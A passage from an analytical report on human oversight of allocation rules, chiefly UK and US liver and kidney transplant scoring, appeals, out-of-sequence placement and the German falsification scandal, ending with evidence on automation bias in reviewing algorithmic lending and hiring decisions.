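The panel approved 128 of the 149 appeals (86%) and declined 19, and hospitals withdrew the other two. It approved 52 of 56 super-urgent appeals and 66 of 83 ordinary ones for adults, and all ten appeals for children. Twelve of the 19 adults it turned down had cancer, mostly of a kind likely to return after a transplant.

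The high approval rate does not show that the panel accepts almost anyone, because centres may have settled some appeals informally before a vote, and doctors have little reason to prepare an appeal they expect to lose.

Of the 118 adults whom the panel approved, 95 received a transplant. Of these, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five years. Hakeem and colleagues compare these rates with about 95% and 83% for adults who have a first, non-urgent transplant in the UK. Survival was higher among the panel's patients even though 20% were on a ventilator and 25% needed kidney support at the time of surgery.

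But the two groups are not directly comparable, as the researchers acknowledge. The panel's transplant recipients had a median age of 39, and younger people usually recover better. The survival figures also leave out the 23 approved adults who never had a transplant, ten of whom became too ill. Many of the patients the panel chose did well, but no one can know how the 19 adults whose appeals failed would have done with a new liver, so the results do not show that the panel was right to reject them.

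The panel's approval puts a patient on the list but does not automatically raise their position. The panel would therefore be of little use to the woman in fourth place, who is already listed. In the US, her doctors could request an exception score to account for the feature that her test results don't reflect.

Repeated approvals may be a sign of a fault in the rule. Hakeem and colleagues suggest expanding the standard criteria to include conditions that the panel regularly accepts, such as acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. Patients with these conditions would no longer have to wait for an appeal, and those at hospitals that seldom appeal would benefit too. Similarly, in June 2025 the chair of the US subcommittee asked whether the network could automate approval for diagnoses that reviewers nearly always accept (OPTN, 2025). The network should first check that the past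 approvals were right, because automation would repeat any leniency in them.

### Why teams decline offers

The most common human intervention in organ allocation requires no panel. A transplant team overrides the ranking whenever it declines an offer.

A transplant team may have good reason to decline a liver and wait for a better one. Suppose the liver on offer would give a patient an 80% chance of surviving a year, and a better one would give her 90%. If she has a 5% risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant before a better one arrives, waiting gives her a chance of 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. If that risk is 15%, waiting gives her only 76.5%. The team should therefore decline if the risk is below about 11%, but the risk is hard to estimate within the 45 minutes allowed for a response.

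*Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) examined which offered livers went unused between 2016 and 2020. In the data used to build its models, surgeons transplanted 78% of the livers from donors who died after a brain injury, but only 31% of those from donors whose heart had stopped. Among the brain-injury donors, the odds that a liver would go unused were about three times as high if the donor had been a heavy drinker and about twice as high if the donor had diabetes.

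Some livers go unused for reasons other than quality. The odds of non-use were about four times as high for livers from blood group AB donors as for those from group O donors, and far fewer patients can receive AB livers. A centre may also be too busy to take another liver. Under NHSBT's policy, an adult programme can normally hold no more than four accepted livers at a time, so it must give one up before accepting a fifth.

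Mehew and colleagues also found that the factors associated with non-use differ from those associated with poor results after a transplant. This may mean that surgeons sometimes decline livers that would have worked well. This can't be confirmed, because nobody knows how an untransplanted liver would have performed. Surgeons may also have seen something the registry did not record.

The odds of a liver going unused rose by about a quarter after the UK introduced its national scheme in March 2018. Offering livers to named patients is unlikely to be the main reason, because the odds rose just as much for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which the new score does not allocate. Both increases were also of borderline statistical significance.

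NHSBT tells centres to explain the risks of different types of organ when they register a patient, including that a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped is about twice as likely to fail, and to obtain specific consent where appropriate. The surgeon and the patient make the final decision about livers that carry certain viruses. In the US, patients must agree in writing before they can receive offers of kidneys in the highest-risk category.

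A woman who agreed in March to consider a higher-risk liver will not learn from this consent form that her team declined one in June, so she cannot ask why or move to a centre that accepts more offers. Centres could regularly give each patient a summary of the offers they had declined for her and the reasons, which would not slow down any single offer.

### Filters that answer for the team

Some US hospitals use software to turn down some kidney offers automatically. Their transplant programmes set offer filters, which block offers of certain kinds of kidney before anyone at the hospital sees them. A hospital might, for example, exclude kidneys from donors over 70 that have already spent more than 12 hours on ice. The national transplant network's software suggests filters for kinds of kidney that the hospital has often been offered and never accepted. The tool became available nationally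 in 2022, and the network later decided to switch on the suggested filters by default, while letting hospitals change them.

Filters save time, which matters because a kidney deteriorates while hospitals consider it. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) examined US kidneys that procurement staff had offered in the normal order. In their test data, no hospital had accepted about a third of the kidneys within the first 100 offers. If filters immediately remove hospitals that never use such kidneys, the offer reaches a willing hospital sooner.

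However, a filter applies a hospital's habits to patients for whom they may be wrong. Suppose a programme has declined 40 kidneys from older donors because most of its patients were young. A 72-year-old who would live longer with an older kidney than on dialysis then joins its list. If the filter stays on for him, no clinician will consider such kidneys for him, and the hospital's record will show no refusals. The doctor who chose the filter made a general rule months earlier, much like a manager who sets a lender's cut-off. Hospitals can limit this problem by exempting particular patients and regularly checking which patients would have received offers without the filter.

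### Going out of sequence to save a kidney

Hospitals may turn down a kidney dozens of times while it sits on ice. In the US, a regional organ procurement organisation recovers the organs and makes the offers. If its staff think the kidney will go to waste before they reach a willing hospital, they may stop following the list and call a hospital they expect to accept it, which is known as out-of-sequence allocation. Federal rules allow a hospital to transplant an organ into any suitable patient if it would otherwise go unused, but require an explanation afterwards.

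The New York Times reported in February 2025 that nearly one in five transplants from deceased donors in 2024 had bypassed patients higher on the waiting list, about six times the share of a few years earlier. It also reported that more than 1,200 people had died over five years after being skipped near the top of a list. It is unclear how many of them would have lived if they had not been skipped, because their own transplant teams might have declined the organs.

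Pollack and colleagues cite several studies that found socioeconomic differences among recipients of kidneys allocated out of sequence. A procurement organisation in a hurry may prefer a hospital that always answers the phone, and the hospital may prefer a patient who lives nearby and can arrive within two hours. Both choices are understandable, but they would favour patients with a car, a flexible job and access to a well-staffed hospital, none of which counts in the official ranking.

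There is a strong case for offering kidneys out of list order. A kidney transplanted into the 200th person on the list does more good than one that is discarded. Staff who place kidneys every night know which hospitals accept difficult ones. Many of the patients they pass over belong to programmes that would have refused the kidney, so following the list strictly would protect those patients' places without getting them a transplant.

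The argument for allocating a kidney out of sequence depends on the kidney being hard to place. Suppose staff send 100 kidneys out of sequence and hospitals transplant all of them. If 30 would otherwise have gone to waste, the practice saved those 30 and only changed who received the other 70. Counting all 100 transplants as successes would overstate the benefit.

There is little evidence that the growth of out-of-sequence allocation has reduced waste overall. Hospitals left nearly 30% of recovered kidneys unused in 2023, compared with about 20% in 2019, according to Pollack and colleagues. Out-of-sequence allocation became much more common over the same period. The rise in waste doesn't prove that the practice failed, since procurement organisations were also recovering kidneys from older and sicker donors, and the network changed its kidney allocation rules in 2021. Waste might have been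 higher without the practice.

It is also difficult to tell early on which kidneys need out-of-sequence placement. Pollack and colleagues, who propose automating part of this choice, tested how well statistical models could predict which kidneys would not be accepted within the first 100 offers. Among kidneys outside the highest-risk category, their most accurate model selected 5,170 for possible out-of-sequence placement, but 1,870 of these (36%) had been accepted within the first 100 offers. An experienced coordinator may do better or worse than the model.

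In 2024 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, told it to draw up a plan to address out-of-sequence allocation. The network has since worked on a common definition and on formal routes for placing organs quickly. A formal route could set the trigger in advance, such as a certain number of refusals or hours on ice, and name the hospitals that have agreed to respond immediately. Staff could still act fast, but they would have less freedom to choose who benefits.

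### The German transplant scandal

In 2012, investigators in Germany discovered that doctors had falsified data about their patients to move them up the waiting list for livers. The first case to become public was at the university hospital in Göttingen. Auditors then checked the country's liver transplant programmes and in 2013 reported systematic violations at four, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster.

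One method was to report that a patient was on dialysis when this was untrue. MELD uses creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and the formula gives dialysis patients the highest value it allows:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Bilirubin rises when the liver fails to clear waste, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A hypothetical patient with a creatinine of 1.0, a bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.5 has a score of 15. If her doctor falsely reports dialysis, the formula uses a creatinine of 4.0 instead, and her score rises to 28. The formula works as designed, but she overtakes every patient with a true score between 16 and 27.

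These doctors had the authority, competence and information to change the result, and some may sincerely have believed they were helping their patients. But a doctor who sees only his own patients can't compare them with the people they will displace. A German patient could displace someone in another country, because Eurotransplant, which allocates the organs, serves eight countries.

A Göttingen court acquitted one surgeon of attempted manslaughter in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. Parliament did not make false reporting of this kind a specific crime until 2013, after he had done it, and the courts did not find that he had intended the death of the patients who were passed over. Several doctors, including one from outside the transplant team, must now agree on listing decisions at German hospitals, and auditors regularly compare reported data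 with patients' files.

The number of organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. The scandal may not explain the whole decline, but people who think that doctors cheat have less reason to donate. If false entries discourage donation, they harm more people than the patients who are overtaken on the waiting list.

### What makes an intervention accountable

The interventions differ in who makes the decision, what record they leave and whether anyone can stop a mistake in time.

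| Intervention | Who decides | What others can check | Can colleagues stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US liver exception | Reviewers who don't know the patient or hospital | The request, the votes and the reasons for votes against | Yes, unless software approves it |
| UK appeal to join the list | The other transplant centres | The appeal, the outcome and later survival | Yes |
| US heart exception | The patient's hospital, with a later vote by a board | The request and the vote | Often not |
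| Declined offer | The patient's own team | A brief reason for the refusal | Rarely |
| Out-of-sequence allocation | Procurement staff and the hospital they call | A code and an explanation afterwards | No |
| False data in Germany | The patient's own doctor | The reported data, if someone compares them with the file | Not before the reforms |

The two liver panels are the most accountable because the people who vote have no patient of their own to promote in that case, and they vote before a particular organ is available. They also have time to review the case. A coordinator with a kidney on ice in the middle of the night cannot convene five reviewers, so colleagues have to agree on the conditions beforehand and check afterwards whether the coordinator met them.

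A recorded reason is of limited use if it is only a code, because "organ quality" could be entered when the liver was damaged or when the surgeon did not want to operate that night. Complete records can also be false, as the German doctors' were, so an auditor has to compare a sample of entries with the original laboratory results.

Auditors also need to follow the patients who lost out. The UK study reports survival for the people the panel helped, but not for those it turned down or who waited longer as a result. For an out-of-sequence kidney, a useful record would include the hours on ice, the number of refusals, the highest-ranked patient staff passed over, and whether that patient's team would have accepted. Without the team's answer, an auditor can't tell whether the coordinator saved a kidney from being discarded or gave away one that the patient could have had.

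## When the rule itself is at fault: the UK liver score

A fault in the rule can go undetected through thousands of reviews of individual cases. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) tends to rank younger adults below older ones whose livers are failing just as badly, a pattern no surgeon could have discovered from a single offer.

### What a reviewer can find in one file

Staff can find an error in a patient's data by checking it against the original record. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission*, transplant centres must send accurate and regular information about every patient on the list, because the computer calculates each score from the latest update. If a nurse types a bilirubin of 15 instead of 150, a colleague who compares the entry with the laboratory report will find the mistake. Correcting it changes only that patient's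 score.

Suppose the colleague opens the file of a 28-year-old with a low score. The blood results, diagnosis and calculation are all correct, but the file doesn't show that a 60-year-old with the same results would score far higher. Even if the colleague compared the two files, they couldn't tell whether the difference was justified, because older patients may be in more danger. To find out, someone has to compare outcomes for hundreds of patients of different ages, including those who died waiting.

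A software mistake can be just as hard to see. When NHSBT updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an untested change also reached the liver scheme and altered how many patients the computer named for a liver. NHSBT removed the change eight days later. A surgeon offered a liver during that time could judge the organ but not the list that had produced the offer.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

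A scheme for allocating livers can prioritise need, utility or benefit, according to the British Liver Trust. Need puts the sickest patients first, while utility favours those who are expected to live longest after a transplant. The UK chose benefit, which is the extra time a patient is expected to live because of a transplant. The charity describes benefit as the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires predicting how long each patient would live with a transplant and without one, and one of those outcomes will never happen.

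The first prediction comes from a statistical model called M1, which estimates how long the patient would survive on the waiting list. The second model, M2, estimates how long the same patient would survive after receiving this particular liver. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the second estimate minus the first, with both counted over five years:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_after(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_waiting(t) dt

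S(t) is the probability of being alive t years from now. Adding up these probabilities over five years gives the average time alive within that period, which the scheme expresses in days. Five years is about 1,826 days, so nobody can score more than that.

To estimate S(t), the model starts with a reference patient. For people without cancer, the original M1 used a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who was not in hospital. The model then adjusts his survival curve, S₀(t), for the facts about the actual patient:

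S(t) = S₀(t)^r, where r = exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is the difference between the patient and the reference patient on one characteristic, and each b is the weight statisticians estimated for that characteristic. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year and another patient's risk is twice as high, r is 2 and the other patient's chance is 0.8², or 64%.

NHSBT built the original M1 from 4,827 waiting-list registrations between 2006 and 2012, and M2 from 3,484 transplants in the same years. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) counts 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, while the current policy lists 16 and six. The difference is probably due to a 2022 update, for which NHSBT's statisticians recommended dropping facts that did not measurably improve the predictions.

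An input can also act as a proxy for behaviour. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues point out that hepatitis C status may predict survival partly because it is associated with injecting drugs and drinking alcohol. The score could then lower one patient's priority because of how other people with the same infection behaved, and a reviewer who confirmed the test result was correct would not notice.

A more basic weakness of the waiting-list model is that there is little evidence about years three to five, because the vast majority of patients have received a transplant, died or left the list within two years of joining. Those who received a transplant were often the ones in most danger, so the patients who remained look healthier than the list as a whole. To correct for this, the original model gave extra weight to patients who were still waiting and resembled those who had received a transplant.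 But this correction can use only facts in the registry, and a surgeon may have chosen a patient for reasons nobody recorded.

### How a five-year limit can reverse the order

The following figures are invented. A young woman and an older man are waiting for the same liver.

| Average years alive | Young woman | Older man |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, without a transplant | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Within five years, with a transplant | 4.8 | 4.5 |
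| Gain over five years | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Within twenty years, without a transplant | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Within twenty years, with a transplant | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| Gain over twenty years | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The man gains more and receives the liver if the gains are counted over five years, but over twenty years the woman gains four years more than he does. If both gains grew evenly after the fifth year, hers would overtake his after about nine years. The two calculations use the same patients and predictions, and differ only in the period they cover.

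The limit also caps the woman's score at 1.2 years, because she would live for 3.8 of the next five years without a transplant. Her score would be no higher even if the new liver lasted her until she was 90.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations to NHSBT's review of the scheme, attributes the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. NHSBT did not choose the limit to favour older people. The organisations want NHSBT to give more weight to the years beyond the first five.

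A longer period would also cause problems, because predictions for year 15 would depend on old transplants done with older methods, and a 65-year-old would rarely outrank a 30-year-old. But NHSBT's stated aim is to increase the life-years gained from donated livers. By that standard, a score that ignores most of the years a young patient would gain is at fault, whether or not the young should have priority.

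### Fewer deaths at first

Substantial evidence supports the scheme. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Before choosing the score, the researchers also tested it on registrations they had not used to build the models.

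The paper has two weaknesses. Several of its authors had helped to design or run the scheme, and its comparison of periods before and after the change may also reflect other changes. NHSBT's simulations partly address the second weakness. Statisticians used 1,194 registrations from 2018/19 to compare actual outcomes with those expected if every liver had gone to the patient the score ranked highest. In reality, 61 patients died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with an estimated 49 under the original score.

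The early improvement may not have lasted. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) gives the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10–11% in the three years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, so in at least one later year patients did no better than before. The pandemic interrupted transplants and the supply of livers varies from year to year, so these figures cannot show whether the score itself became less useful. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

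An overall death rate can also fall while one group does worse. Suppose 1,000 patients join a list, of whom 200 are young. A new rule raises deaths among the young from 5% to 8% and lowers deaths among the other 800 from 12% to 10%. Total deaths fall from 106 to 96, so an annual report giving only the total would make the rule look like a success. Anyone monitoring a score therefore needs results for each group the score could affect differently, and has to choose those groups before knowing which have a problem.

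### Patients with liver cancer

NHSBT's monitoring committee fairly quickly found the first group-wide problem, which was that the computer was selecting few patients with liver cancer. In November 2019, 20 months after the scheme began, the doctors and others who advise NHSBT on liver transplants (the Liver Advisory Group) agreed to set up a working group on updating the score.

NHS Blood and Transplant published the working group's results in November 2021. Patients with cancer made up 21% of the simulated waiting list but received 12% of the transplants. Under the original score alone, they ranked first for 5% of livers. Some had received livers without ranking first, presumably because teams had declined offers for the patients ranked above them.

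The statisticians traced much of the problem to the reference patient. Survival on the list differed from year to year, so the original models included the year in which each person joined. But they treated all new patients as if they had joined in the earliest year, which was 2006 for people without cancer and 2009 for people with it. In two simulations that used the same updated data and differed only in this choice, cancer patients ranked first for 3% of livers with the earliest year and 21% with the latest. Clinicians checking a cancer patient's tumour size and blood results would not have seen this setting.

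The working group tried 14 versions. The one it recommended used data up to 2016, treated new patients as part of the most recent group of years, and replaced the unreliable survival curves with simulated ones based on published research. This version put cancer patients first for 15% of livers.

Despite this improvement, the recommended score was expected to produce fewer patient-years of life than the original. The original's total was 4,086 and the recommended score's was 3,886, about 5% lower. Estimated deaths were almost identical, at 49 and 48. The working group made a judgement about fairness that no model could have made for it when it rejected versions that it thought gave cancer patients too little or too much priority.

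NHSBT introduced updated estimates on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the advisory group decided to look into the problem. In March 2023 *The Lancet* published a letter about the scheme with the words "Implausible algorithm output" in its title. Ian Rowe, a liver specialist who had sat on the working group, co-wrote it. Two years later PSC Support and the other organisations were still asking whether the update had worked for cancer patients.

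### Younger patients

The same results paper contained a warning about age. Its figures also show how hard such a pattern is to see.

| Age | Patients on the list | Actually received a liver | Would have received one under the recommended score | Actually died or became too ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–39 | 205 | 91 (44%) | 78 (38%) | 8 (4%) |
| 40–49 | 171 | 65 (38%) | 53 (31%) | 4 (2%) |
| 50–59 | 409 | 183 (45%) | 169 (41%) | 21 (5%) |
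| 60 and over | 394 | 213 (54%) | 252 (64%) | 28 (7%) |

The actual gap between the youngest and oldest groups was about ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 18. A year of national data was only just enough to distinguish it from chance. At a transplant centre with a seventh of these patients, the interval would run from 12 points in favour of the young to 32 in favour of the old. Even a doctor who remembered every patient there could not have been sure of a pattern.

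The last column supports NHSBT's position, because patients over 60 were nearly twice as likely as those under 40 to die or become too ill for a transplant. Giving older patients some priority may therefore save lives.

The working group recommended the score even though it gave more livers to older people. It explained that this happened because the score treated cancer patients, who tend to be older, more fairly. That is probably not the whole explanation, because compared with what really happened, the score gave 16 more livers to patients with cancer but 39 more to people aged 60 and over.

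A modelling study published in 2024, which PSC Support quotes, provided clearer evidence. Researchers calculated scores from synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over had a median TBS of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups' liver disease was equally severe by the UK, European and American urgency scores. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list.

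The study also shows that the five-year limit is only part of the problem. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for both groups, at 1,599 days for older patients and 1,573 for younger ones. The difference in scores came from the waiting-list model, which predicted that older patients would live 263 days without a transplant and younger ones 861. A younger patient with that prediction could not score above 965 days even with a perfect result from surgery, well below the older group's median score.

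The score may therefore have two faults, which need different remedies. Counting more years would give younger patients credit for their long lives after a transplant, but it would not correct M1 if the model overestimates how long they can wait. The researchers warned that the waiting-list data may be biased, and M1 has the least evidence about the later years, on which a prediction of 861 days partly depends.

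In November 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because 78 livers would have gone to adults under 40 under the recommended score. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and three colleagues argued that the five-year limit seemed like a minor technical choice but had life-or-death effects.

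NHSBT has defended the scheme mainly by pointing to the fall in deaths. Allen and colleagues add that NHSBT continues to monitor the score and investigate signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage. The fall in deaths does not resolve the complaint about age, because a score can save lives overall and still rank one group too low. A difference between age groups does not by itself prove that the score is wrong, either. Comparing patients of different ages with equally severe disease is more informative, and the size of the gap between them needs a better justification than NHSBT has given.

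### Who could have acted earlier

The designers had the first opportunity to check the formula, before the first offer in March 2018. They could have entered the same blood results twice, with ages of 30 and 60, and compared the scores. That test did not require waiting for deaths or years of monitoring. The designers would have had to explain a large difference, though it would not have settled whether the formula was wrong.

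The working group had the next opportunity in 2021. NHS Blood and Transplant lists its eight members as six doctors and two statisticians, with no patient representative. A representative of younger patients might have asked why a correction for cancer patients should leave younger patients with fewer livers. The Liver Advisory Group, which received the recommendation, could have asked the same question. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, the advisory group's role includes helping to ensure equity of access for all patients.

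NHSBT could act faster when it chose to. On 23 May 2023, less than eight months after the update, it set the weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. But other changes stalled. The charity PSC Support complained in *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to a draft of the formal review, that NHSBT had left agreed adjustments unimplemented for more than five years.

### No way to contest a ranking

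PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. The group describes patients' anxiety and frustration at not being able to understand or query their priority. The National Appeals Panel could not help them because it decides only who may join the list.

Patients' own doctors can bypass the score for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because transplant centres choose who receives them. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some patients whom the national ranking disadvantages. This human safeguard against a fault in the rule is uneven, since it depends on a doctor noticing the patient's disadvantage and on a suitable liver reaching that centre, and it leaves the rule unchanged for everyone else.

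The workaround can also hide the fault, because if doctors give younger patients more of the livers that the score does not allocate, total transplants by age will look more balanced than the score's ranking really is. NHSBT's ninety-month review rightly analyses the two kinds of liver separately. It found that the age distribution of recipients had changed over time for both, but the statistical test it used does not show which ages gained or why.

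The experience of people with PSC shows why a group's complaint needs checking against several measures. In the 2018/19 data, 55 of the 111 PSC patients on the list (50%) received a liver, compared with 47% of all patients, so they were not at a disadvantage on that measure. But neither that figure nor the death rate shows how long patients waited or how ill the survivors became. One patient quoted in PSC Support's joint response waited more than three years and had to give up work by the second year.

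### The review of 2025

NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. The seven patient organisations wanted independent experts to check the calculation, the score to take account of quality of life, and NHSBT to reconsider how the score treats age. Their response was open for signatures for a week, and 103 people signed it.

The draft that PSC Support commented on largely met these demands. It recommended that the score no longer use age as an unadjusted variable and proposed a simpler calculation based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors included. Standardised exception points would give certain diagnoses extra priority. Patients and doctors would get a tool for calculating scores, and an appeals process for disputes about priority would start immediately.

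These proposals would change both kinds of safeguard. The new formula would address the fault for everyone, while an appeal could help a patient whose illness the formula still fails to describe. The calculator would support both. Patients could use it to see their ranking, which they need to do before they can challenge it, and researchers could use it to test pairs of patients who differ in only one respect.

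A score based on need also has drawbacks. The sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant, which was a reason for basing the score on benefit. As PSC Support accepts, there is no well-tested way to measure quality of life across different liver diseases, and a measure that relies on patients' own reports could give an advantage to those who describe their symptoms most forcefully.

The review is now complete. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that it was moving into implementation under two leaders. One is Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical letter in *The Lancet*. Doug Thorburn, who headed the review committee, had chaired the Liver Advisory Group during the 2021 update. Both men know the score well, but the review would have been more independent with a chair who had not helped to oversee the score. Manas gave no starting date for a new score.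 NHS Blood and Transplant reported 781 people on the liver list at the end of March 2025.

### Correcting the kidney rule and the patients' records

The US transplant network dealt more thoroughly with a fault in its kidney rule. It changed the rule and then corrected the records of the people the fault had affected.

Waiting time is a major factor in US kidney allocation. Adults who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate it when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute or below. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine in the blood, and a widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the studies used to develop the formula, Black participants had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

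If a Black patient's estimate was 18 without the adjustment, the formula raised it to 20.9, above the limit of 20 for starting to accumulate waiting time. A white patient with the same blood test, age and sex could start immediately, but the Black patient had to wait until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3. If the estimate was falling by two points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 delayed the start by around 16 months.

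A doctor reviewing this patient's file would have found a correct blood test, a correct calculation and a standard formula. The error was that the formula applied an average difference between groups to each person, using a racial category that is a poor indicator of an individual's kidney function. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula that does not include race. From July 2022, the transplant network prohibited the use of race-based estimates for listing patients.

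This change alone would have helped only future patients, because people already on the list would have kept start dates that were months or years too late. From January 2023, the network gave hospitals a year to identify the Black patients on their kidney lists whom the old formula had delayed, look for evidence that they had qualified earlier, and apply for corrected dates. Hospitals also had to inform their patients about the process, so patients didn't have to discover the fault and file a complaint themselves.

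The Associated Press reported in April 2024, citing UNOS, that more than 14,300 Black patients had received corrected waiting times by mid-March. The average correction was two years. One woman, Jazmin Evans, had joined the list in 2019 but should have been on it in 2015. More than 2,800 of the patients with corrected times had since received a transplant, though it is impossible to say how many would have received a kidney by then without the correction.

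The remedy needed both a new official formula and a review of individual records. Individual reviewers could not have justified thousands of new dates while the old formula was still the official standard. The network could not calculate the new dates centrally because the evidence was in old laboratory results at hospitals and clinics. Patients who had rarely seen a doctor had fewer results to use as evidence, so the remedy may have worked least well for those with the poorest access to care. It came too late for anyone who had died waiting. Other patients moved down the ranking, but only relative to people who should have been ahead of them all along.

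The UK cannot copy this remedy exactly because the TBS does not count waiting time, so there is no date to correct. A new formula will only change the ranking for the next liver. But NHSBT could recalculate the past rankings of everyone still on the list, identify patients the old score repeatedly ranked too low, and ask their doctors to check whether they have become sicker since. Exception points could then give those patients some of the priority they lost.

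## Whether reviewers correct the system's errors

A reviewer with the power to change a result can correct a mistake or make a new one. Review therefore helps only if the mistakes it corrects would have done more harm in total than the mistakes it introduces.

### A measure of what review adds

Suppose a lender's system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers check them all. They correct 15 of the errors but also change 20 correct decisions to wrong ones. The lender ends up with 55 errors, five more than without reviewers, although it could truthfully claim that its staff corrected 30% of the system's errors.

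A simple count treats every error as equally harmful. A better measure is:

net value of review = (errors corrected × average harm of each) − (correct results spoiled × average harm of each) − cost of the reviewers' time

Ignoring cost, these reviewers reduce harm overall only if the average error they correct would have done more than 20/15, or 1.33, times the harm of the average error they introduce.

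The answer also depends on whose harm counts. Suppose the 15 corrected errors were wrongful refusals of applicants with a 4% risk of default, and the 20 new errors are loans to people with a 14% risk, whom the lender should have refused. Using the figures from the first section (£200 earned on a repaid loan, £2,300 lost on a default), the lender gains an average of £100 from each correction and loses £150 on each new error, so it is £1,500 worse off overall. But if a wrongful refusal costs an applicant £400 in more expensive borrowing, and an unsuitable loan costs the borrower £200 on average, applicants gain £6,000 and lose £4,000, so they are £2,000 better off overall. A study that measures only the lender's profit therefore cannot show whether review protects borrowers.

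The system's own error rate matters just as much. The reviewers corrected 30% of the errors and made about 2.1% of the correct results wrong (20 of 950). If those rates stayed the same, the reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected unless the system was wrong often enough.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 21 | 28 |
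| 50 | 15 | 20 | 55 |
| 100 | 30 | 19 | 89 |
| 200 | 60 | 17 | 157 |

If each kind of mistake does equal harm, these reviewers prevent as much harm as they cause when the system is wrong in about 6.6% of cases. A lender that improves its model may therefore make a helpful review process harmful. In practice the two rates could also change, because reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

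### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Psychologists first studied it in aviation in the 1990s, when participants in simulated flights followed faulty automated prompts even though their other instruments were correct. It may explain some of the 35 errors that the reviewers missed, but not all of them, because a reviewer who sees only a credit record with a false entry has no other evidence that the entry is wrong.

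Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction by distrusting a system without good reason, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them rely on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat human forecasters. In the same way, an underwriter who sees one absurd refusal might go on to overturn several sound ones.

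The AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. Article 14 contains no matching warning about distrust, although a measure that makes reviewers more sceptical can reduce automation bias and increase distrust. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people often follow wrong recommendations but also make mistakes by relying on a system too little, and that they find it hard to judge either the system's accuracy or their own.

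Separating the two failures requires an experiment that compares decisions made with good advice, bad advice and no advice. Few studies of real lending can do this, because a lender will not knowingly give its staff bad advice about real customers.

### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

For a European Commission Joint Research Centre study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. About a third worked without AI. Another third used a system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used one that considered both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

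The experiment used a game instead of real loans. Earlier participants had received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could return as much or as little as they liked. The bankers had to choose the applicant who would return more, and their pay depended on how much the applicant they chose had returned.

The professionals mostly distrusted the systems. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but professionals with AI earned no more than those without it.

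Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. The system that ignored gender removed this preference, while the biased system led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The researchers had warned them that relying on the biased system might have this effect, but they followed it as readily as the other one. They therefore lost much of the benefit of good advice and did not protect applicants from bad advice.

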